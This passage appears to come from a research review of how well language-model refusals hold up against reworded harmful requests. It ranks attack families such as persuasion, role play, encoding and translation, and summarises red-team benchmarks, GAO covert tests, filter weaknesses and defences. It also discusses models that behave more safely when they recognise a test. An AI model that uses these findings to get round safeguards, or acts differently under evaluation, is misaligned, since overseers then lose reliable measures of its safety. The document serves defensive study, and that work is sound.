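They used 25 collections of pre-training data. For each collection they took three models with 1 billion parameters, which differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data. They then ran the same safety training on two separate copies of each model, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of thousands of harmful prompts 20 times. Some prompts used one of 91 attack templates, which are fixed texts that people wrote to surround a harmful request.

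The researchers ranked the templates on one model and checked whether the ranking held on another.

| What differed between the two models | Same template ranked first, % of pairs | Lead of 10 to 20 points reversed, % | Lead of more than 20 points reversed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety examples | 67 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| The pre-training run, on the same data | 27 | 25.3 | 8.9 |

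If one template beats another by 15 points on a single model, repeating the pre-training on the same data would have about a one in four chance of reversing their order. When the data also differed, the share of reversals rose only slightly, to 26.6%. Larger leads were more reliable, but not certain to hold.

Much of the difference came from particular combinations of template and request. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, then compared what was left. The combinations that worked were still very similar across models from the same pre-training run, but much less similar across models from separate runs. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that different forms undo refusals of different requests.

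It's unclear how far the result extends to large chatbots. The models were tiny by current standards, and each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts. All 91 templates are also broadly similar attacks, so the study shows that the ranking within a family is unstable, which is less surprising than instability between families. The study measured how often models didn't refuse, which is a looser standard than harmful compliance. The judge also missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

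The safety training also varied little. When the researchers retrained three of the pre-trained models with other public safety data, separate runs still differed by about as much as before, but the later preference training stayed the same. Commercial developers' training methods differ much more, and those differences could matter more than the randomness of pre-training.

### Why some studies find much larger effects

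The effect of a change of form varies widely across the studies in this table. The compliance rates are averages over models, except for the restyling benchmark, where they are averages over all replies.

| Study | Changes | Harmful compliance, plain, % | Harmful compliance, changed, % | Judge saw the original request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Paraphrase, Chinese, mixed languages, indirect questions | 12.4 | 10.5 | Yes |
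| Maple and colleagues | 11 known attacks | 11.1 | 18.7 | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Five persuasion techniques | 36.4 | 74.6 | Yes |
| Galisai and colleagues | Five literary and scholarly rewrites | 3.8 | 55.1 | No |

The strength of the change probably explains most of the gap. Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases had to stay fairly close to the original wording, and they gave the model no reason to help. The literary rewrites hid the request in an unfamiliar kind of text and added a demanding task. SORRY-Bench supports this explanation. It used the same models, requests and judge for every change, and persuasion still raised compliance about 33 points more than style changes did.

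Results also depend a good deal on which models a study includes. Restyling would have looked like a modest problem if Galisai and colleagues had tested only Anthropic's models, and a severe one if they had tested only Kimi K2.5.

Sampling more replies can widen the gap further. Zhou and colleagues took one reply per form at temperature 0, whereas studies that keep the worst of many replies find more harmful compliance. Nguyen and colleagues report a ranking that reversed when the number of replies changed. On the older model Vicuna, a method that nests stories inside stories succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, and a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers limited both methods to five replies per request, the story method succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. They also cut the rewriting method from five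 separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

The other major difference is in the judges. Even those that see the original request make more errors on some kinds of reply than on others. On a set of replies that people had labelled, the judge in Maple and colleagues' benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. That rate must have been much lower on other replies, because the judge flagged only 18.7% of the benchmark's replies under attack as unsafe. Such differences can change how the attacks rank.

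### Which parts of the order recur

The most consistent finding is that adding a reason, a role or a structured format to a request gets past refusals more often than disguising its letters. This pattern appears in SORRY-Bench, in Latif and colleagues' repeat of that test and in Franco's tests of recent Claude models. Maple and colleagues found the same pattern with different attacks. Role play and stock templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and structured formats did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small alterations to the text each produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

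Maple and colleagues used the settings that had worked best for each attack on three development models, so careless preparation doesn't explain why the encodings ranked low. But the models may have failed to read some of the encoded requests, in which case the low rates are weak evidence about their refusals. Niloy and Rahaman's study remains an exception because it found obfuscated prompts more successful than any other type, though it was less well controlled.

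Even where the ranking holds, the size of the effect varies between models. Three of the eight models tested by Maple and colleagues (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests, while in the three smallest, the rate of unsafe replies rose by about 21 points on average. Resistance to persuasion also varies. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), it was the main difference between three recent Anthropic models.

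Translation's place in the ranking is the least settled, because it depends on both a model's language skills and its safety training. The ranking of different ways of changing the language may be more consistent across models. *Minionese* (2026) reports that the order of these changes was the same on three open models. Writing the request in Latin letters succeeded most often in two groups of languages that normally use other scripts, and mixing languages succeeded most often in another group. Success rates still varied widely between models. In that last group, ordinary translation succeeded about 35% of the time on Aya and nearly 80% on Llama 3.1 8B.

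Three models are too few to establish a general order, and Zhou and colleagues' results don't follow the same one. In their test, mixing English and Chinese never produced more harmful compliance than translating the whole request into Chinese.

Models from different companies also share many weaknesses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests that varied in language and tense. Of 480 prompts, 200 (41.7%) succeeded on all three models. The separate success rates were 61.9%, 73.3% and 59.2%, so if the models' failures had been unrelated, only about 27% would have succeeded on all three. Some of the overlap may come from milder requests that any model would be more likely to answer.

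Some of the overlap may come from similarities in how models represent text internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) combined 33 attacks with 313 harmful requests and compared these representations across models. The more similar two models' representations were, the more often the same prompts succeeded on both. Training one model on another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more alike, and attacks then carried over between them more often. This similarity could explain why the broad ranking recurs across companies while the best attack on any one model is hard to predict.

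## How do commercial chatbots hold up in 2026?

Commercial chatbots vary widely in how well their refusals hold up. In tests published since July 2026, the best-protected models resisted nearly all the attacks testers prepared, while others gave dangerous help after automated attempts costing less than $300. Even the best-protected models sometimes fail, and some fail much more often when the tester can continue the conversation. Most public scores combine several types of change into one number, so they are better evidence of which models are safer than of which changes work.

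### How safety filters change the result

A request to a commercial chatbot may pass through an input filter, the model and an output filter, and any of the three can stop the chatbot from giving harmful help. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the research organisation GovAI, separates safeguards built into the model from those a company adds when it deploys the model, such as monitoring and access limits.

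Filters can change which perturbation family works best, because they may catch some forms more often than others. Suppose a model on its own complies with 50% of persuasive requests and 10% of encoded ones. An input filter blocks 90% of the persuasive requests, where the harmful subject is in plain view, but only 10% of the encoded ones, which it mostly can't read. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the compliance rates for the whole product are

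persuasion: 50% × (1 − 0.9) = 5%

encoding: 10% × (1 − 0.1) = 9%

Persuasion works five times as often as encoding on the model alone, but encoding works nearly twice as often on the product.

It is hard to predict whether this happens in practice. The two open filters in *Unread or Unenforced?* missed nearly all encoded requests, which would favour encoding as an attack. But *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) found that current defences were strongest at checking the literal text of a request and weaker against manipulation of its apparent intent, which would favour persuasion and fiction. Output filters add to the uncertainty because they check the reply, so the form of the request may affect them less. Finding a product's ranking therefore requires testing the whole product.

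Filters also make it hard to judge a model from its refusals, as with GPT-5.5's blocked replies in Latif and colleagues' test. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* found a much larger effect when it sent the same biology research prompts to 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. If other services refused 10% of prompts, for instance, odds 21 times higher would mean a refusal rate of 70%.

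Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code in 99.8% of cases, so the researchers attribute the effect mainly to the service around the models rather than to the models' parameters. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 78 once they allow for similarities among replies from the same model.

A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing almost everything. Nine of the models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. *RefusalBench* accounts for this with Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok's J is therefore at least 0.92 and Kimi's at most 0.09.

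Grok's good result didn't extend to restyled requests. Grok 4.20 complied with them far more often than average in Galisai and colleagues' benchmark. A model can therefore be good at separating harmful from harmless requests in ordinary wording and still comply with harmful requests that have been restyled.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

In *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index that puts commercial and open-weight models on one scale. The index combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Scale AI designed FORTRESS to measure both resistance to misuse and over-refusal on topics related to national security and public safety.

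The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons that could kill many people. It leaves out subjects such as political bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This should avoid debatable requests like those Chouldechova and colleagues found in an older test set, but it also means a good score isn't evidence of how a model handles less clear-cut requests.

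The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore lose points. The drawback is that two quite different models can get the same score. Take a simple average with an invented weight of two thirds on refusals:

- A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores (2 × 98 + 70) ÷ 3 ≈ 89.
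- A model that refuses 88% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores (2 × 88 + 90) ÷ 3 ≈ 89.

The second model fails to refuse six times as many harmful requests. Anyone worried mainly about misuse should look at the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, including any filters, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to measure what a determined person could get from each model, because anyone running an open-weight model can turn its filters off. But it is a poor way to compare safety training, because if a commercial model scores 10 points higher than an open-weight one, the filters could account for the whole difference.

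Separating the effects requires knowing whether the service or the model refused each request. The launch article has separate sections on this and on the adversarial techniques. Even with that information, if a service blocks a request before it reaches the model, we can't tell what the model would have done. A low rate of model refusals on a heavily filtered service therefore isn't evidence of weak safety training.

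### What counts as a break

The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for four leading models, which the researchers tested in July through the developers' APIs with safeguards in place. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

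Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester put together. The table shows how many were universal jailbreaks and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by an expert | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
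| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. Random and expert attacks did best in the same areas, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

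Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have universal jailbreaks, even though 1,000 random tries found none. The true share of technique combinations that work as universal jailbreaks could be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Timm and colleagues' techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even 0.1% would be over 100,000 universal jailbreaks. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more effective against well-defended models but cost more.

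Nor do the zeros mean that these models never gave harmful help. An attack that worked on half of the requests in an area wouldn't count. The judges make the standard stricter still. In a check against 600 human-labelled replies, they missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones. If those error rates applied to an attack that really worked on 90% of requests, the measured rate would be

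0.764 × 90% + 0.023 × 10% ≈ 69%

which is below the 75% threshold. The counts in the table are therefore probably too low, although the errors are too small to explain the gap between the models.

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only on biological threats, where the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero. In the other four areas, the number was similar or higher.

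The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, gives the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. An attempt may be a single message or a conversation. The table shows the three newest models with published results, all from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical, % | Biological, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
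| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These rates are for a single attempt. Repeated attempts would succeed more often, although a company may suspend an account that keeps asking.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In its November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contest rates depend partly on who takes part and what they try, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the table.

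The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. Its resilience gap is

safe replies to plain requests, % − safe replies under attack, %

For the averages in Maple and colleagues' test, which included no commercial chatbots, the gap is 88.9 − 81.3, or 7.6 points.

The resilience gap comes closest of these measures to showing the effect of a perturbation, because the plain requests serve as a control, but it doesn't measure overall safety. A model whose rate of safe replies falls from 99% to 92% has a gap of 7 points, while a far more dangerous model whose rate falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of only 2 points. The gap can also be negative, as it was for three models in that test.

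These measures can make the same model look very different. A model that gave harmful help in 3% of attempts could have no universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's definition and a resilience gap close to zero. The 3% matters most to someone who wants one dangerous answer. FAR.AI's measure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable answers to many questions, as a complicated weapons project might require.

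### Single requests and conversations

A model that resists single requests may do badly in a longer conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to its replies. The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the models. The single-request figures for Amazon's Nova models are calculated from the published differences.

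| Model | Single requests, % | Conversations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally safe on single requests, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate in conversations of all 15 models, although it failed on about a third of single requests. Of the 36 possible pairs of these nine models, 23 are in the same order in both columns and 13 are in the opposite order, so the two rankings agree only weakly (Kendall's tau = 0.28).

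The Nova results suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. The attack success rate on Nova Lite was almost 35 points lower in the multi-turn test, but the same attacker with the same requests shouldn't do much worse with more turns, because they can always stop after one message. Conley and Chang appear to have used different requests in the two tests, with hate speech and profanity prominent among the single-turn ones. The table is good evidence that a score on one test doesn't predict a score on the other, but weaker evidence about how longer conversations affect a given request's chance of success.

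Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved its failure rate in conversations and lowered it on single requests. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make commercial models harder to break, because it gives the model or a monitor more opportunity to notice an attack. But Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 complied more often in thinking mode. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on how the developer has trained the model to use it.

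Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that finished products use. Their figures may therefore overstate how often ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini could get the same replies. Filters could also change how the models rank.

### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used covert accounts to ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with an attack using explosives or an attack on the electrical grid. In under 12 hours, each product gave them enough information for such an attack. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) quotes GAO's summary, which calls the results "verified, feasible attacks".

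Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that all four products refused the prompts investigators had written in advance, but that the investigators then succeeded by improvising in response to the replies. All four would have passed a safety test that used only the prepared prompts. This fits Cisco's finding that low failure rates on single requests can rise sharply in conversations.

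The failure rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted by response or by whole test. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is 0.9% of responses, similar to the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests. The failure rate was four out of four when counted by whole test.

GAO had outside specialists assess the plans and checked some of the details itself, but it couldn't verify every step. As Brinsa explains, a plan counted as viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack would succeed. This check is more demanding than those used in most benchmarks.

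Readers can't use these tests to rank the companies. GAO ran one test on each product, assigned the two scenarios at random and published the results under letters instead of names. The companies have also updated their products since the spring.

Safeguards other than refusals took effect only after the investigators had the information. One company suspended the covert account after the test had ended, and two deleted parts of the chat history the next day, although GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were deliberate. Such measures might still stop someone who needed weeks of help, but benchmarks that count only individual replies don't measure them.

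### When a model can recognise a test

All of these scores would be misleading if models behaved more safely in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use but with only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of a benchmark's requests, its measured compliance rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

or about a third of the true rate. Two models with the same true rate could then get different scores just because one was better at recognising tests.

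This could also distort a ranking of the types of change. A stock template or a block of encoded text may look more like test material than a chatty message with a made-up reason. If so, templates and encodings would seem less effective than they are, and persuasion's lead over them would look too large. Researchers could check by sending each changed request twice, once alone and once within an ordinary-looking conversation, and comparing the difference across types of change. They would need to do the same with harmless requests to make sure the conversation itself wasn't affecting refusals.

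Some testers took precautions that make it less likely that a model has seen the test before. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers' training data won't include them, and Timm and colleagues rewrote publicly known attacks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. But a new request can still look like a test. GAO's approach was probably harder to recognise, since its investigators used consumer accounts, posed as people with little knowledge of AI and wrote most of the successful messages as they went along. That approach is slow, though, and nobody can repeat it exactly on the next model.

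### Which scores show the type of change

Few of these sources help with the question of which changes work best on commercial products.

| Source | How it breaks down the results | Main obstacle to ranking families |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | One index from five evaluations, with techniques covered separately | The index itself mixes techniques and over-refusal |
| Gray Swan | By model and risk area | The headline rates combine all attacks |
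| Timm and colleagues | By technique, model and area of harm | Numbers replace the names of the techniques |
| MLCommons | By type of harm, and by attack in version 1.0 | Version 1.0 tested only open-weight models |
| Conley and Chang | By type of prompt and conversation strategy | The ranking uses success rates, not changes from plain requests |
| GAO | By product, under letters | GAO withheld its techniques |

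Withholding the techniques makes sense for safety, because a public list of what works best on each product would help attackers. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the ranking found on open-weight models holds for products with filters.

Conley and Chang give the most detailed breakdown for commercial models. Among their single requests, light paraphrases had the second-highest success rate of any prompt type, at 29.2%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing made little difference, because Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, and their figure is a success rate, not a rise over the original wording.

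In conversations, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Average success rates for five strategies ranged from 20.0% to 29.9%, while each strategy's success rate differed by at least 79 percentage points between the most and least resistant models. Averages naturally differ less than the best and worst of 15 models do, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

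## How should a ranking decide what to fix first?

A developer should usually start with the fix that prevents the most harm relative to the work it takes and the problems it causes. The change with the highest compliance rate may not be the one to fix first, because few people may use it or the answers it produces may be of little use. A fix can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and if it targets a common kind of writing, such as slang, even a small rise in these refusals affects many people.

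### From compliance rates to expected harm

The usual way to estimate a risk is to multiply how often something happens by how bad it is. For a family of changes f, this gives

H(f) = N × Δ × S × U

where N is the number of harmful requests people send in that form, Δ is the rise in compliance over plain requests, S is the severity of the harm and U is the usefulness of the answers, from 0 to 1. If a fix removes a share r of this harm and costs K, its value is

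V(f) = r × H(f) − K

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe one month of use of a chatbot that complies with 5% of plain harmful requests. One point is the harm done by refusing one harmless request, so a severity of 20 means one fully useful answer to a harmful request does as much harm as 20 needless refusals.

| | Literary restyling | Persuasion | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
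| Harmful requests | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Compliance rate | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| Extra harmful answers | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Severity | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Usefulness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm, points | 600 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm removed by a fix that halves it | 300 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Harmless requests newly refused | 50 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Value of the fix, points | 250 | 1,200 | 500 |

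Literary restyling has the highest compliance rate but does the least harm, because few people make the effort to use it. Slang does the most harm, but fixing it also causes the most needless refusals, because so many people write that way for harmless reasons. Weighing those refusals against the harm makes persuasion the first thing to fix.

The order could easily change again. If the persuasion fix took 12 weeks of work and the slang fix took 4, the slang fix would be worth more per week (125 points against 100). If literary restyling mainly produced answers about weapons, with a severity of 200, fixing it would be worth 2,950 points and come first by a wide margin.

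Benchmarks measure the rise in compliance, and some judges also rate how useful the answers are, but no benchmark measures how many people use each form, which this calculation also requires. A company can estimate this number from its own records, although it will miss harmful requests that its filters don't recognise. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies that other people run.

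How easy a change is to make gives a rough idea of how often people will use it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the most effective attack on Claude Fable 5.1 was a persuasive rewrite, which also took the least effort of any attack in the study because it needed no repeated attempts. Even attacks that refined a request repeatedly often worked early. With one of them, 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 came at the first step. Effort is therefore unlikely to keep people from using persuasion, though these results don't show how many people do.

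### When several changes undo the same refusals

Two changes with high compliance rates may break refusals on the same requests. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, persuasion gets the chatbot to help with requests 1 to 30, role play with 1 to 28, and slang with 31 to 40. A tester with time for only two changes would find 30 failures by choosing the two with the highest rates, persuasion and role play, but 40 by choosing persuasion and slang.

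What matters is each change's marginal value, which is how much it adds to the union rate:

marginal value of f = union rate with f − union rate without f

Once a test includes persuasion, role play adds nothing and slang adds 10 points. A tester can start with the most productive change, then keep adding whichever remaining change adds the most.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, for example, indirect questions got harmful help from DeepSeek-V3 with about four requests (1.1%) that it had handled safely in plain English. Leaving indirect questions out of the test lowers the union rate only from 25.1% to 24.9%, or one request, because the other forms also exposed the rest. Overlap like this is why about three of the five forms were enough to find 85% of the failures.

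How much a fix helps depends on why persuasion and role play succeed on the same requests. If both work because the model doesn't recognise certain requests as harmful, teaching it to recognise them could fix both. If they work for separate reasons, fixing persuasion alone would leave requests 1 to 28 open to role play, and only two requests would become safe in every form. A fix that covers both would then help far more than a perfect fix for either one.

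GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help with 62 requests in at least one of the five forms, including 50 in Chinese. But 26 of those 50 also got harmful help in plain English, so a fix that worked only on Chinese would make at most 24 requests safe in every form.

Sometimes a model's inconsistency is the better thing to fix first. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.6% of the harmful requests in some forms but not in others, compared with 15% to 18% for the two GPT models. Some of the replies that weren't refusals were harmless. Still, training Gemini to treat different wordings of a request alike could help more than working on any one form.

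### Decoding and screening

The natural remedy for encoded or disguised text is a program that replaces lookalike letters, deletes invisible characters and decodes formats such as Base64 before a safety filter reads the text. One encoding can sit inside another, so the program has to repeat these steps until the text stops changing, and the filter has to check every version. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which concerns AI agents that make payments, describes this design as an extension of its own scanner, which already caught lookalike letters and invisible characters but needed a decoding step to catch Base64.

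*Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured how well such programs work against instructions planted in a text to sway a model's choice, but not against harmful requests. One program, written with the list of attack families in mind, cut the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5% but left the rate for another group of obfuscated attacks at 15.5%. Another program cut the two rates to 23.7% and 11.3%.

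A cleaning program undoes only the changes it has rules for. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an attack that kept making random character changes succeeded 89.0% of the time with or without such a program. The program could undo only one of the attack's three kinds of change, so the 100 versions of each request were all still different after cleaning.

Cleaning the input also doesn't stop requests that rely on meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a 2024 contest in which people tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were protected by instructions and two filters. Cleaning could stop the other three types of request, which were disguised as code, written as numbers or split into pieces, but no combination of filters blocked all four types.

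Decoding requests is therefore an easy fix for a narrow problem. Most models already comply with fewer encoded requests than plain ones, so the fix is urgent mainly when a model can decode an encoding that its filter can't.

Catching translated requests requires a filter that understands the language. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six screening models on 100 harmful requests translated into Chinese, and each missed between 8% and 14% of them. The differences between the six were too small to show which was best. Safety training in many languages can make the model itself refuse harmful requests more reliably, but it also makes the model refuse some harmless ones.

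A classifier that reads the answer could cover several families at once, because persuasion and slang change the request but the answer usually comes in ordinary language. But the classifier that Maple and colleagues built to score their benchmark missed 16.4% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it screened 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 84 harmful replies and block about 3,750 safe ones.

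That calculation is too pessimistic for a real product. Maple and colleagues measured the errors on replies to attacks, which are harder to judge than ordinary replies, and they tuned the classifier to miss as little harm as possible. The calculation still shows why a filter's false alarms matter as much as its detection rate when most users are harmless.

Tuning a filter only on harmful text can cause many false alarms. *Baszta* (2026) first set the thresholds of its Polish safety classifier on a collection that contained no safe text, and the classifier then flagged every safe text as crime. Setting them on a mixed collection reduced false alarms to 5.5%. However, the classifier's F1 score on the harmful collection, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

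### Training models to refuse reworded requests

Filters that look for suspicious text are poorly suited to catching harmful requests that use persuasion or a change of style. The obvious remedy is to train on harmful requests worded in many ways.

Classifiers provide some evidence for this. Baszta, a Polish classifier whose training data included invented harmful prompts in the style of known attacks, caught 58.6% of plain harmful prompts and 55.1% of those with a role-play or fictional frame. Sójka, a Polish classifier trained without such prompts, caught 43.8% and 33.1%, respectively. The difference between the two declines was of borderline statistical significance, and both classifiers missed a large share of harmful prompts even without a frame.

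Training on particular changes can also improve refusals for those changes but not for similar ones. When Lin and colleagues trained Vicuna with an extra space before each reply, the model became much better at refusing after an added space but not after added punctuation.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried a more general method called ABS-Align. It trains on no reworded requests. Instead, it aims to stop refusal from depending on a small number of neurons, the simple computing units that make up a model:

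1. A program compares the model's activity on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, and picks out the neurons whose activity differs most.
2. The researchers switch off the most important fifth of these neurons and train the rest of the model to prefer safe replies to harmful ones, using direct preference optimisation.
3. Every 200 training steps, they switch off another fifth, so the model has to learn to refuse using other neurons.
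4. After training, they switch all the original neurons back on.

They tested the method on four small models, using ten of SORRY-Bench's changes. With it, Gemma 2 2B's compliance fell from 31.59% to 13.86% on requests in slang and from 19.77% to 12.50% on requests phrased as questions. The next table gives the published rates, in percent, averaged over six changes of style (including misspellings) and four persuasion techniques.

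| Model | Style, before | Style, after | Persuasion, before | Persuasion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.8 | 11.1 | 65.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 16.9 | 58.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8 | 23.5 | 77.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.2 | 9.8 | 93.6 | 53.2 |

The fix lowered every rate but changed the ranking differently in each model. In Gemma, persuasion's lead over style shrank from 39 points to 5. In Qwen, the lead stayed above 40 points, and the four persuasion techniques still succeeded 48% to 58% of the time. Persuasion would therefore be an obvious next priority for Qwen but not for Gemma.

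It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from switching off neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also trained a copy of Gemma without this step. Against an attack that disables safety neurons, the harmfulness score was 0.71 for the original model, 0.52 for this copy and 0.23 for the full method. They report no comparison like this for slang or persuasion, so ordinary preference training on the same examples might account for much of the fall in those rates.

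They also give no compliance rates for plain requests. Without these, we can't tell whether the models became less sensitive to wording or just refused more harmful requests overall. Either would be an improvement, but only reduced sensitivity to wording would fix the problem with perturbations. They left out encodings and translations.

### Sorting failures by the defence that missed them

A developer can't tell directly from a ranking of changes which part of the system to repair. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (February 2026), Dhahbi and Thimmaraju propose sorting failures by the defence that should have caught them. They describe four checkpoints, which examine the request's wording, the request's purpose, the answer's wording and the answer's purpose.

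They designed 13 techniques, each meant to get past one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. The study covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 3,312 tests in all. A judge rated each reply from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The weighted score is

weighted score = average rating ÷ 3

so a model that always gave most of the requested information, but never all of it, would score 67%. The table gives the weighted scores in per cent.

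| Checkpoint the technique targets | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Wording of the request | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Purpose of the request | 62 | 45 | 72 |
| Wording of the answer | 87 | 51 | 78 |
| Purpose of the answer | 82 | 80 | 78 |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that defences acting on the answer are the weakest, but their results don't establish this, because the techniques aimed at the answer also gave the request a respectable purpose. A success could therefore be due to the stated purpose, the unusual answer format or both. They also didn't test a separate filter, and they describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not a claim about how the models are built.

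Some of the techniques also changed what the user was asking for. A good answer to "How would an inspector tell that someone had baked bread at home?" may be of little help to someone who wants to know "How do I bake bread at home?" The judge couldn't check for this because its instructions included the category of harm but not the original request. Partial answers also accounted for most of Claude's weighted score on techniques aimed at the purpose of the request. The score was 45%, but only 3% of its replies were rated as full compliance.

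Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge, so it rated its own replies. Its ratings matched manual labels on 91 of 100 replies, which is reasonable, but this doesn't solve the problem of the missing request.

The evidence does support a simpler distinction between odd spelling and stated purpose. All three models resisted altered letters and split-up words, which scored slightly lower than plain requests, but they were much weaker when a request came with a respectable purpose. These results match the broad order in SORRY-Bench and suggest improving how models judge purpose before improving how they handle odd spelling.

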